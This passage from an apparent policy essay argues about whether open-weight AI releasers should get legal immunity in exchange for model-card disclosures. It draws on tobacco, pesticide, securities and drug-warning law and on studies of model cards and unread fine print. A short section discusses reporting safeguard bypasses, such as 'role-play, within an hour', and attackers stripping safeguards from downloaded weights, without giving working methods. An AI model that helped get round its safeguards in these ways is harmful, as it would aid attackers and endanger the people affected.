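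This is a better precedent for releasers than *Cipollone*, but the protection came with extensive supervision. Before selling a pesticide, a manufacturer must give the EPA the product's formula, test data and possible adverse effects, and the agency can refuse to register it. Afterwards, the manufacturer must report new evidence of harm or face civil and criminal penalties. The EPA can demand more data, require a new warning or stop sales, and it must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can petition the agency to act, and can sue if it refuses.

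The protection also covers only what the EPA has reviewed. The Court distinguished an earlier case about whether a pesticide worked as its label promised, in which the claims survived because the EPA had not checked that promise. By the same reasoning, a model card that no agency has checked would not displace any liability.

Both AI bills look more like the original 1947 version of this pesticide law, under which the government could not refuse to register a product, so registration did not show that the label complied with the law. Congress gave the EPA real powers of review in 1972, and only then protected pesticide labels from differing state requirements. The AI bills would grant this kind of protection without a similar review.

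Expert review can also be wrong. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, as a probable carcinogen, and in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out an EPA decision on the chemical. If the EPA is mistaken, people like Durnell have lost valid claims. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the ruling left him without a remedy. The majority interpreted the statute and did not judge whether Congress had made a good exchange. The law firm Dechert expects the majority's reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which have similar statutes, but AI developers have none.

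### Warnings to investors

The closest precedent for a disclosure-for-immunity law comes from the stock market. Companies often forecast their sales or profits, and investors who lose money when a forecast fails may sue. According to CFO magazine, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 lets a court dismiss the claim at once if the company identified the statement as a forecast and attached warnings.

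The statute protects a forecast if it came with "meaningful" cautions, if it was immaterial, or if nobody knew it was false. A company needs to meet only one of these conditions, so on a literal reading, executives who knew their forecast was false are safe if the cautions were good enough. *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012) argues that courts should read the exemption narrowly to protect investors.

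Congress limited this protection. Investors can still sue over false statements about the present, and the government can still prosecute fraud. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* notes that the safe harbour covers only companies that file regular public reports. The safe harbour also excludes a company's first sale of shares to the public, when investors have little history to check a forecast against. A newly released model has no history, yet both AI bills would protect its developer from the first day.

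Judges have sometimes enforced the requirement that warnings be "meaningful". In 2015 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Harman International, which makes audio equipment and car electronics. Most of Harman's cautions were boilerplate, stock phrases that almost any company could use, and the rest were misleading in light of what had already happened. The court required warnings specific to the company and tailored to the forecast, as quoted in Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds Boilerplate Forward Looking Statements Are Not Entitled To PSLRA's Safe Harbor*. Pillsbury adds that a company gets no protection from warning of a "possible" risk that it knows is already occurring.

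On that standard, a model card warning that Ergo "may make mistakes" would not protect Amazon. A warning that Ergo "may confuse units" would not protect it either if Amazon's tests had shown that Ergo regularly did. The RISE Act requires developers to document known failures, but its peer standard for model cards is easy to meet if every card is vague.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology firms published more forecasts after the law passed, especially the firms that had faced the greatest risk of lawsuits. This supports the claim that fear of liability keeps companies quiet, but it does not show that the exchange produced better information. Companies often want to publish forecasts anyway, and the equivalent for a model's releaser would be claims about what the model can do.

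The cautions correspond to a model card's warnings, and here the signs are worse. A company has a reason to write boilerplate if it expects judges and regulators to find fault less often with a long, generic list of risks than with a short, specific one. CFO, reporting on a study in *The Accounting Review*, described a continuing dispute over whether the cautions encourage useful disclosure or give companies "a license to lie".

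Judges also tend to rule on the cautions before investors can demand internal documents. The securities lawyer Rosen found only one decision in nineteen months in the early 2000s that did not concern a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the outset. Congress intended these early rulings to spare companies long and costly inquiries into what their executives had known. The same procedure would be a serious weakness for a model card, because without the test records, the patient's lawyers could not show that Amazon knew about the confusion over units and left it out of the card.

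Investors can manage with weak warnings better than patients can. Analysts and professional funds read company filings, and their trades move the share price, so even an investor who reads none of them may pay less for a risky share. Investors can also decline to buy, or spread their money over many companies. None of this helps a patient whose hospital has installed an agent built on Ergo.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

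Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by giving an adequate warning to the doctor who prescribes it. *Conning the IADC Newsletters* quotes a court's reason for the rule, which is that the doctor makes an individual judgement based on "a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The patient cannot lawfully obtain the drug without a prescription, so the law ensures that someone qualified to understand the warning decides whether to prescribe it.

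The rule changes who must receive the warning, but it does not give the maker immunity. A patient can still sue the maker for giving the doctor an inadequate warning, or sue the doctor for carelessly ignoring a good one. The warning matters so much because chemists often can't remove a drug's side effects without losing its benefits. In a case about the drugs Zithromax and Daypro that later reached the Kentucky Supreme Court, a federal judge called them "desirable but unavoidably unsafe" and concluded that the crucial question was therefore whether the warning was adequate.

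Some courts make exceptions when the doctor's judgement plays a smaller part. A mass vaccination may go ahead without anyone weighing the risk for each patient. A woman choosing an oral contraceptive often makes much of the decision herself. A company that advertises a drug directly to the public is trying to influence patients before they see a doctor.

The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals went further in 2007 and refused to adopt the rule. It held that drug makers have the same duty to warn consumers as other manufacturers. According to Arnold & Porter's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2014), the court thought that consumer advertising and internet sales had weakened the relationship between doctors and patients, and saw no point in a rule that would need so many exceptions. The state's legislature adopted the rule in 2016, so the court's position remained a minority view. Its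 argument still applies to AI, where there may be no intermediary.

A pharmacist who uses the hospital's agent resembles the prescribing doctor in having a licence, knowing the patient's prescription and being able to reject the agent's answer. But the doctor receives a warning about the drug the patient will take, while the pharmacist may not even know that the agent contains Ergo. A software company has also retrained the model since Amazon described it. The RISE Act similarly relies on professionals, but it may not require Amazon to get its model card to this pharmacist. Anyone can download Ergo without a professional licence, so for most uses there is no professional between Amazon and the person affected.

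### When a warning is not enough

American courts once gave warnings more weight. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts may choose to follow. The 1965 Restatement let a seller who gave a warning assume that people would read and obey it, and did not consider a product defective if it was safe for anyone who followed the warning.

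In 1998, the Institute rejected that approach in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under comment l to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so. It may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place, because the warning may never reach some users, and others may not pay attention or may have little motive to comply. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

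The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in 1998. A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a label on the tyre that warned against doing so and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, because the company could have used a safer tyre design. Popova and colleagues make the same distinction in public health, defining warning labels as messages about dangers that product design cannot eliminate.

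Suppose Amazon's engineers could have removed the confusion over units with a week of further training. Under comment l, a frank warning on the model card would not excuse them for releasing Ergo without that training. If removing the confusion would have ruined the model's ability to program, the warning might be enough. To decide, a court would need to know what the repair would have cost and how it would have affected the model. If the developer had met the conditions in the two AI bills, either bill would normally prevent the court from considering those questions.

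Comment l applies less clearly to deliberate misuse, because a criminal who removes Ergo's safeguards has not simply missed a warning through inattention. A criminal might even use a detailed card to find weaknesses to exploit. The victims of an attack would also find it harder than the patient's lawyers to propose a better design, because adding a safeguard that anyone can remove may not count as a better design. They would have to propose a lasting change, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and show that the model would still have been useful without that material.

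### Suppliers and the companies they supply

Two older rules come closer to the relationship between Amazon and the software company. Under the sophisticated-user rule, a supplier need not warn people about dangers that their training should already have taught them. In 2008 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a certified air-conditioning technician who said a manufacturer should have warned him that heating a common refrigerant can produce poisonous gas. Technicians with his certification could reasonably have been expected to know about this danger.

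A related rule covers a supplier that sells to a knowledgeable business and relies on it to warn everyone further down the supply chain. Under the California Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Webb v. Special Electric*, the supplier must either warn its buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on.

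Special Electric supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer that knew asbestos was dangerous. But the asbestos was crocidolite, an especially harmful kind, and the evidence did not establish that Johns-Manville knew about the added danger. The court upheld a verdict against Special Electric for a man who had handled Johns-Manville's pipes and developed cancer. The distinction matters for AI because every software company knows that language models make mistakes, but may not know that Ergo confuses milligrams with micrograms.

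Webb's conditions would be hard for Amazon to meet. It can publish an adequate warning, but it doesn't know who downloads the weights. The downloader could be an experienced medical software firm or a student, so Amazon can hardly show that it reasonably relied on a particular company to pass the warning on.

Under the component-supplier rule in section 5 of the same Restatement, a company that supplies a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product if the part itself was defective, or if the company substantially participated in integrating the part and the integration made the product defective. The supplier does not have to inspect its customers' designs, so a maker of ordinary switches need not study every machine that contains one.

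A hard case for this rule arose when Vitek, a small Texas company, used Teflon from the chemical company DuPont in jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996 because the Teflon was not defective and DuPont had not designed the implants. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon, but DuPont spent millions of dollars defending itself. Other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers of implant materials if they deliver what their contracts specify.

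Supporters of immunity for releasers could cite this history. A volunteer who gives a model away earns even less from a hospital's product than DuPont earned from an implant, and might stop releasing models after one expensive lawsuit, even after winning it. But protecting DuPont left the patients without compensation, because the company that had designed their implants could no longer pay them.

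The comparison also depends on whether the fault came from Ergo or from the software company's fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning caused the confusion over units, Ergo was like the Teflon, a sound material in a bad product, and the component-supplier rule could protect Amazon without a new statute. If Ergo confused units before the fine-tuning, the component itself was defective and Amazon would remain liable. A disclosure-for-immunity law therefore adds the most protection when the original model was at fault. When the fine-tuning was at fault, the releaser already has its strongest case for protection, and the law adds little beyond sparing it the cost of proving that case.

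### Whether an open-weight release fits

These rules were defensible mainly to the extent that the warning could reach a competent reader, the injured person could decline the risk, and someone could still be held liable. No rule fully met all three conditions.

| Rule | Who receives the warning | Could the injured person decline? | Who could still be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette label | The smoker | Yes, but addiction makes it harder | The maker, for fraud, broken promises or a defective design |
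| Pesticide label | The user, after EPA review | A user could, but a neighbour may not | The maker, for a defective design |
| Cautions on forecasts | Investors and analysts | Yes, by not buying the shares | The company, for false statements about the present |
| Learned intermediary | The prescribing doctor | Usually, by refusing treatment | The doctor, or the maker if its warning was inadequate |
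| Sophisticated buyer | A knowledgeable business | Often not | The buyer, or its supplier if relying on the buyer was unreasonable |
| Component supplier | The maker of the finished product, if the part needs a warning | Often not | That maker, or the supplier of a defective part |

Ergo comes closest to meeting the conditions when Amazon knows its customer. A large cloud company that signs Amazon's separate hosting contract has engineers who can test the model. The company can also refuse to offer the model, and can afford to compensate people if a court finds it liable. Amazon could also show whom it relied on and why. The patient still has no chance to decline, but is more likely to find a defendant able to pay.

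A warning is a weaker substitute for liability when the download is anonymous. The software company may be competent and insured, but Amazon cannot check. If the company is neither, a statute that removed the claim against Amazon would leave the patient worse off than Durnell, because an agency had at least reviewed the label in Durnell's case.

The case for replacing liability with warnings is weakest for the victims of a deliberate attack. The attacker most needs to obey the warning but intends to ignore it and probably can't pay damages, and the victims have no chance to refuse the risk. Yet SB 3444 would offer immunity in this situation. If a tobacco company's label stopped protecting it from lawsuits, the smokers suing it would at least have seen a warning, but a warning would have been no use to a family whose relative died in a chemical attack.

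Legislators could write a narrower law in which warnings replace liability only for failure-to-warn claims. It could require specific warnings checked by an agency and apply only when the releaser had supplied a competent and insured customer. Amazon could comply by giving Ergo only to customers it had approved, but Ergo would then not be an open-weight model, because strangers could no longer download the weights.

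## What open-weight model documents say and omit

Releasers of popular open-weight models already publish model cards without being promised immunity. The cards usually describe a model's design and abilities in detail but are vague about its dangers. A law that grants immunity in exchange for disclosure would therefore have to change what releasers write, but some of its incentives could make the cards worse.

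### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for words linked to twelve kinds of risk, using categories from NIST, the US government's standards agency. For example, words beginning with "hallucinat" or "fabricat" counted as mentions of the risk that a model makes things up. They also checked whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy.

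Of the 500 models, 99.6 percent had a card, 85 percent had an explicit licence, 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields, and only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy. The last figure would almost double if it included Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up 19.2 percent of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. They also doubt that the policy binds anyone, since most Qwen models come with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that broadly permits use for any purpose.

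Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the number of safety words in a model's card, so a larger audience apparently does not lead developers to write more about safety. The number varied greatly by developer, with many of the words appearing in cards from Meta and Google and few in Qwen's.

However, all 500 models were already popular, which makes any effect of popularity harder to see. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 67 percent had a model card. Half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words.

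A keyword count also can't tell a warning from an unrelated use of the same word. Chae and colleagues' list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit", and their list for harmful bias includes "bias". Qwen's card for Qwen2.5-7B, a model recently downloaded about 684,000 times in a month, has no safety section. But it advertises "improved capabilities in coding and mathematics" and lists "Attention QKV bias", a set of numbers the model adds during its calculations, among the model's features. If Chae and colleagues searched for the words exactly as printed, this card would count as covering both weapons risks and harmful bias. That may help explain why they found matches for weapons risks in 256 cards. They describe no separate method for finding safety-specific fields, so the 75.2 percent could be too high for the same reason.

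The method also misses useful warnings. The sentence "This model confuses milligrams with micrograms" would have helped the hospital most, but it contains none of the listed words. A card that admitted "we did not test for bias," however, would count as a match.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and roughly 60 percent named uses for which the model was unsuitable. Together, the cards had 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a software company comparing several models can't just look under the same heading in each card.

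### A warning someone can use

Chae and colleagues object most to safety sections that rely on general statements such as "may generate harmful content". These sections omit what the releaser tested, how the model failed and which conditions made failure more likely, so nobody can repeat the test or plan around the result.

In the Ergo example, a vague disclosure would be that the model "may make mistakes in medical settings". Suppose Amazon had instead published this:

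> In 2,000 simulated medication orders, the model replaced micrograms with milligrams 38 times. In 35 of those cases the order used the abbreviation "mcg". We tested the original weights in English and have not tested any fine-tuned version.

Both statements would be true and concern the same risk. The software company could not act on the vague one because it applies to every language model. With the specific one, the company could add a separate check on doses, make the agent spell out units, and repeat the 2,000 orders after its own fine-tuning.

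Chae and colleagues have drafted a safety card template to encourage this kind of detail. For deliberate misuse, the releaser records how the model responded to a direct harmful request, a paraphrase, a role-play and a conversation that escalated gradually. A sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests". The releaser also gives the test's size and date, and whether a person or another AI model judged the answers. Other fields cover known failures and anything the releaser did not test.

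The template would help less with an accident like the overdose. Its medical checklist covers whether the model avoids giving prescription instructions and refers people to a doctor, but not whether it gets a dose right. Amazon could tick every box and still have an agent that confuses units. It could report that error in the open-ended field for known failure modes, but only if it had already found it.

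Chae and colleagues' other main complaint is that releasers often omit the sources of a model's behaviour. Many developers train a model partly on text that another model wrote, or use another model to judge its answers during training. The new model can then reproduce the older one's tendencies and mistakes. Suppose Ergo had learned from another company's model to confuse units, and the hospital used that same model to check Ergo's work. Both would tend to make the same error, and the hospital would take their agreement as a sign that the work was correct. To prevent this, the template has fields for the names of the earlier models, what each contributed, and how much of the training data came from them.

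The paper acknowledges that releasers have reasons to describe their own models favourably, and it suggests outside audits and checks by sites such as Hugging Face. It does not propose trading disclosure for immunity, and it leaves liability law outside its scope. Its model licence keeps the usual clause disclaiming the releaser's liability to people who accept the licence. As with Ergo's licence, that clause would not bind the patient.

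### Open weights without open documents

A company can publish a model's weights and very little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models as of May 2025. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 89.4 percent of the decisions. After they settled the rest, the companies could correct the results or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

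The final average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had made several indicators stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent.

The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models averaged 35. Most of this difference came from IBM. Without it, the open developers averaged 39. The index has five indicators for risks and five for mitigations, the steps a developer takes to reduce those risks:

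| Developer | Overall score out of 100 | Risk indicators met | Mitigation indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five open developers | 50 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Average of the eight closed developers | 35 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The open developers led mainly because they disclosed more about data and computing. They did slightly worse than the closed developers on mitigations, and the three most influential of them disclosed almost nothing about risks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4. Across both groups, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

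A high score means that a company disclosed information, which may be inaccurate or of no use to a hospital. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. xAI got 14 points in the index and met none of its risk indicators, but Mamirov and colleagues gave it about 80 percent, among the best scores of any developer. They gave safety topics much more weight, used AI models as graders, and included documents for a newer xAI model. Because specialists can rank the same company both near the top and at the bottom, each side in a dispute over the RISE Act's peer standard could easily find an expert to support it.

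### What a releaser cannot know or should not publish

Even an honest releaser can report only the failures it has looked for and found. Testing a model on a few hundred examples easily misses a rare error. If an error occurs with probability p in each medication order, the chance that a test of n orders reveals it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Ergo confuses units once in 10,000 orders and Amazon tests it on 300. Amazon would have about a 3 percent chance of seeing the error, so it would probably report, truthfully, that it had found none. But a hospital with 2,000 orders a day would get a wrong dose about every five days. Amazon would need to test about 30,000 orders for a 95 percent chance of catching the error. That may be practical for one well-defined task, but Ergo can do thousands of tasks, and Amazon does not know which people will choose.

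A good model card can at least show what testing left unknown. "We found no errors in 300 orders" lets the software company work out that the error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which it couldn't do without the number of orders. If the card also names the tasks that nobody tested, the company knows where to begin its own tests.

The card becomes less reliable once someone changes the model. Fine-tuning Ergo on pharmacy records could remove the confusion over units, make it worse or introduce a new error. Chae and colleagues therefore limit their template to the exact version that the releaser tested, and they want anyone who adapts a model to retest it and update the card. But Laufer and colleagues found that the card for an adapted model was on average about half as long as the card for the model it came from. About 30 percent of adapted models had cards whose wording indicated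 that they were generated automatically. The chain can also be longer than the one from Amazon to the software company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7 percent of downloads were of models that had been adapted at least twice.

Restrictions on use can disappear in the same way. Licences with acceptable use policies account for a growing share of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. But Laufer and colleagues found that when downstream developers changed a model's licence, they tended to replace restrictive terms with permissive ones, even where this might have broken the original licence. A hospital could therefore receive an adapted model without the releaser's warnings or restrictions.

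Amazon could reduce this problem by fine-tuning Ergo in a few likely ways and publishing what changed. For instance, it could check how much training removes the safeguards, or whether training on medical records affects how Ergo handles units. It could not test every adaptation, since people will invent many after the release.

Some information is also dangerous to publish. A warning about micrograms helps hospitals and gives a criminal very little, but a warning that the model's safeguards fail against a particular sequence of prompts helps both the software company and the criminal. Chae and colleagues' template has fields for the most effective way of bypassing the safeguards and for the effort it takes. A releaser could answer in general terms, such as "role-play, within an hour", and keep the working prompts private. The software company would then know not to rely on the safeguards,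 but the criminal would still have to find the prompts.

Secrecy protects less with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because attackers can experiment on their own copy for as long as they like and nobody can suspend their account. Publishing a well-known weakness may save an attacker only a little time. Withholding is easier to justify when a test reveals something attackers could not easily find themselves, such as which biological tasks the model performs better than most experts.

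Neither bill has a good rule for security redactions. The RISE Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, doesn't allow them, even though the rating instructions that developers must publish could include examples of dangerous answers. SB 3444 allows them without requiring a justification, so a company could cite security to hide an embarrassing result.

### How immunity would change what releasers write

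Immunity could make some releasers more candid. Wan and colleagues, like Nobel and colleagues, suspect that the risk of lawsuits is one reason companies publish less about their models' dangers than about their abilities. The RISE Act would give Amazon a strong reason to document the confusion over units.

But fear of lawsuits is probably not the main reason companies stay silent. Anthropic told the index's researchers that it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google cited trade secrets and the risk that exact computing figures could help "bad actors". Companies might not admit that they fear lawsuits, but IBM met all five risk indicators without immunity. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues think business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risk. Granting Meta or DeepSeek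 immunity would not bring them such customers.

A card that discloses more could also come with a less safe model. Suppose again that removing a flaw costs $200,000 and prevents an expected $500,000 of harm a year, this time from pharmacists' use of Ergo. If victims could recover all their losses, Amazon would fix the flaw. With immunity, it could publish a warning instead and owe nothing, unless a court found that decision reckless. Amazon would then have a financial reason to fix the flaw only if the warning would cost it more than $200,000 in lost business. If the warning would cost it only $50,000, publishing it would be cheaper than fixing the flaw.

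This calculation assumes that the lawsuits would succeed. If victims could recover only a fifth of their losses, Amazon would expect to pay $100,000 a year. If it considered only the next year, it would leave the flaw in place even under present law, and might tell nobody. Immunity would then make safety only slightly worse, and would at least make the flaw public. How much immunity reduces safety therefore depends on how well liability works now, which is hard to measure because so few cases have been decided.

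Immunity would also encourage releasers to warn of everything. Under the RISE Act, a developer could lose its protection by omitting one known limitation. Since adding a warning takes little effort, a cautious lawyer would list every failure the engineers had seen and many they had only imagined. The warning about micrograms might be buried among more than a hundred others. The bill requires "clear and conspicuous documentation", and a judge could rule that a buried warning is neither. But that ruling would come after the accident, and until then releasers would probably copy one another's lists, as companies reuse boilerplate in their cautions to investors.

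Requiring numbers would make disclosures harder to pad. A releaser can warn that a model may confuse units without testing it, but has to run a test to report 38 errors in 2,000 orders. Chae and colleagues also want to avoid overloading readers, although they argue that downstream developers are sophisticated enough to use detailed documents. But their template makes numerical safety benchmarks optional and puts more emphasis on a model's origins. A legislator who used it as a condition of immunity would need to make at least some test results compulsory.

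The most harmful incentive is to avoid learning about a risk. In a negligence case, Amazon cannot defend itself by saying it never ran a cheap and obvious test. But the RISE Act requires documentation only of "known" limitations, so if Amazon runs a test and finds a serious flaw, it must disclose the flaw and may lose sales. If Amazon skips the test, it has nothing to report and normally keeps its protection.

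This strategy has limits. A court might find it reckless to ignore an obvious danger, and under the peer standard Amazon would face pressure to test medication orders if every competitor did. But almost any model card would pass if a court compared a new open-weight model with those of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which together met two of fifteen risk indicators.

SB 3444, as filed in the Illinois General Assembly, does not let a developer openly skip testing for catastrophic harms, but it does let the developer choose tests that are unlikely to find any. Suppose a developer can either ask its model general questions about chemistry or hire chemists to find out whether the model would help them make a weapon. The chemists are more likely to find a real danger, but also more likely to produce evidence of recklessness. The developer would lose its immunity because of such evidence, so its lawyers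 may recommend the general questions.

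## Whether mandated disclosures are read and judged correctly

A model card that reports 38 errors in 2,000 medication orders can prevent an overdose only if somebody reads it and judges the risk correctly. Governments have required disclosures about loans, surgery, food and much else for decades, and researchers have often studied what readers do with them. Most people ignore long documents, and even attentive readers misjudge what they learn. Brief disclosures that people see while making a choice have worked better, although the best-known success now looks less impressive.

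### Why disclosure may fail

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010; final version 2011) makes the broadest case against mandated disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred rules that require one party, such as a mortgage lender, surgeon, dog breeder or traffic school, to give another standard information before a decision. After reviewing studies from many of these fields, they concluded that disclosure regularly fails because it depends on lawmakers, disclosers and readers all doing difficult jobs well.

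Lawmakers have to identify a real problem, choose disclosure over other remedies, select the right information and describe it clearly. They often act after a "trouble story", such as a family losing its home to a lender. Disclosure appeals to them because it costs the government almost nothing and doesn't restrict prices or products. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state the cost of credit in a standard form, passed the Senate 92 to 0. Because new trouble stories keep appearing and nobody campaigns for shorter forms, lawmakers usually add to a disclosure when it fails.

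The discloser then has to interpret the law, gather the facts and find words for them. A doctor who must mention the significant side effects of aspirin could choose from more than twenty, including heartburn, hives and a life-threatening allergic reaction. Ordinary words also mislead. European guidelines used "common" for side effects in 1 to 10 percent of patients, but in one study patients took the word to mean about 45 percent and doctors about 25 percent. Readers would be prone to the same mistake if a model card said Ergo "commonly" confuses units. Numbers don't fully solve the problem, because patients who received percentages also overestimated the risk.

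Readers have to notice the disclosure, find the relevant part, understand it and apply it to their own decision. One study tested a group in which most people had some college education, and 40 percent could not solve a basic probability problem or convert a percentage to a proportion. Another team tried unusually hard to explain to patients how health insurers' payments might influence doctors, mailing them the information, telephoning them, repeating it and quizzing them. Most patients still could not answer more than half the questions correctly.

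All these steps must succeed, so modest failure rates compound quickly. If a disclosure has to pass six independent steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the disclosure works with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Perfecting one step would raise this only to 33 percent. Real steps are not independent, since a clear document is easier both to understand and to use, so the actual probability is probably higher. But the calculation helps explain why lawmakers tend to be disappointed when they only rewrite a form.

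Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish between the overload caused by a single long form and what they call the accumulation problem, the burden of all the forms together. They illustrate accumulation with Chris Consumer, an invented, conscientious man who reads every disclosure he encounters in a day. He reads the labels on his pills and his toaster, then a website's 3,350 words of terms and the towing company's policies, and falls asleep over his mortgage papers. Each disclosure might look reasonable to the lawmaker who wrote it, but no lawmaker is responsible for the total.

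A useless disclosure can also do harm. Collecting the information costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, which would matter to volunteer projects that release models. Well-educated readers get most of the benefit, but everyone pays for it through higher prices. Most relevant here, disclosure can weaken other legal protections. American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term partly because the seller hid it, so a seller who discloses the term correctly may get to keep it, even if no customer reads it. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would deliberately give disclosure a similar effect.

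The argument became more sweeping over time. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) said that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The original article was more careful, accepting that very simple information can help and that disclosure need not fail in every case. That version is easier to defend, partly because the article surveys many studies without calculating how often disclosure fails. Ben-Shahar and Schneider offered no universal replacement for disclosure. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urged policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help with each.

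### Almost nobody opens the document

Researchers can easily test whether people read software licences, because web browsers record which pages shoppers open. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used the January 2007 browsing records of 45,091 American households to study visits to 66 software companies whose websites let shoppers see the licence before buying but did not make them open it. A licence counted as accessed if a shopper had it open for even one second.

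In an early version of their study, Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or 0.05 percent. Of the 3,534 people who started to pay, 6 had opened one that month, or 0.17 percent. The typical visitor who opened a licence spent 29 seconds on it, while the sellers' licences averaged 2,277 words, which would take an adult about eight minutes to read. In the published version, which covered 48,154 visitors and 90 companies, they again found only one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

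People were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and free programs, perhaps because they trusted them less. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but a warning from a famous company may get the least scrutiny as a result.

Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 software retailers and found that prominent licences attracted hardly more readers than obscure ones. The few people who read a licence were just as likely to buy when its terms strongly favoured the seller as when they did not.

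The software company PC Pitstop tested whether people read its licence by hiding in it an offer of $1,000 for anyone who wrote in to claim it. According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the first claim came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Seventy-four percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. All participants then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and to take each user's first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses.

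Older people were only a little more careful. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 to 86. Of these, 77.6 percent skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4 percent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

These two experiments probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers had told the older group that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little reason to study the terms. The browsing records avoid this weakness because those shoppers were spending their own money. Surveys understate the problem. In one that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, 83.7 percent of more than 2,000 people claimed to read privacy policies, but in a laboratory study none of 120 people clicked on the link to the policy.

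Expertise does not seem to make people read routinely. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) reports a small survey of 144 computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the European Union, in which fewer than 11 percent in each region said they always read a website's privacy policy. Reading the policy of a website one visits at home is different from reading the documents for a product one is building, but the result is a reason not to assume that specialists read everything they can understand.

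The people in all these studies were deciding whether to accept legal terms, and a mistake would rarely have injured anyone. A hospital buying an AI agent to handle prescriptions has much more at stake. The studies also predate AI models that can summarise a long licence in seconds. These models could make reading much easier, but someone still has to suspect that the document contains a problem to ask about.

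### Whether a few careful readers can protect everyone

Low readership would matter less if a few readers could force sellers to offer good terms. Economists call this the informed-minority argument, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed for contract terms in 1979. If a seller cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones, it has to offer everyone the same terms, and it may offer good ones to avoid losing the careful buyers. Careless buyers then get good terms without reading them.

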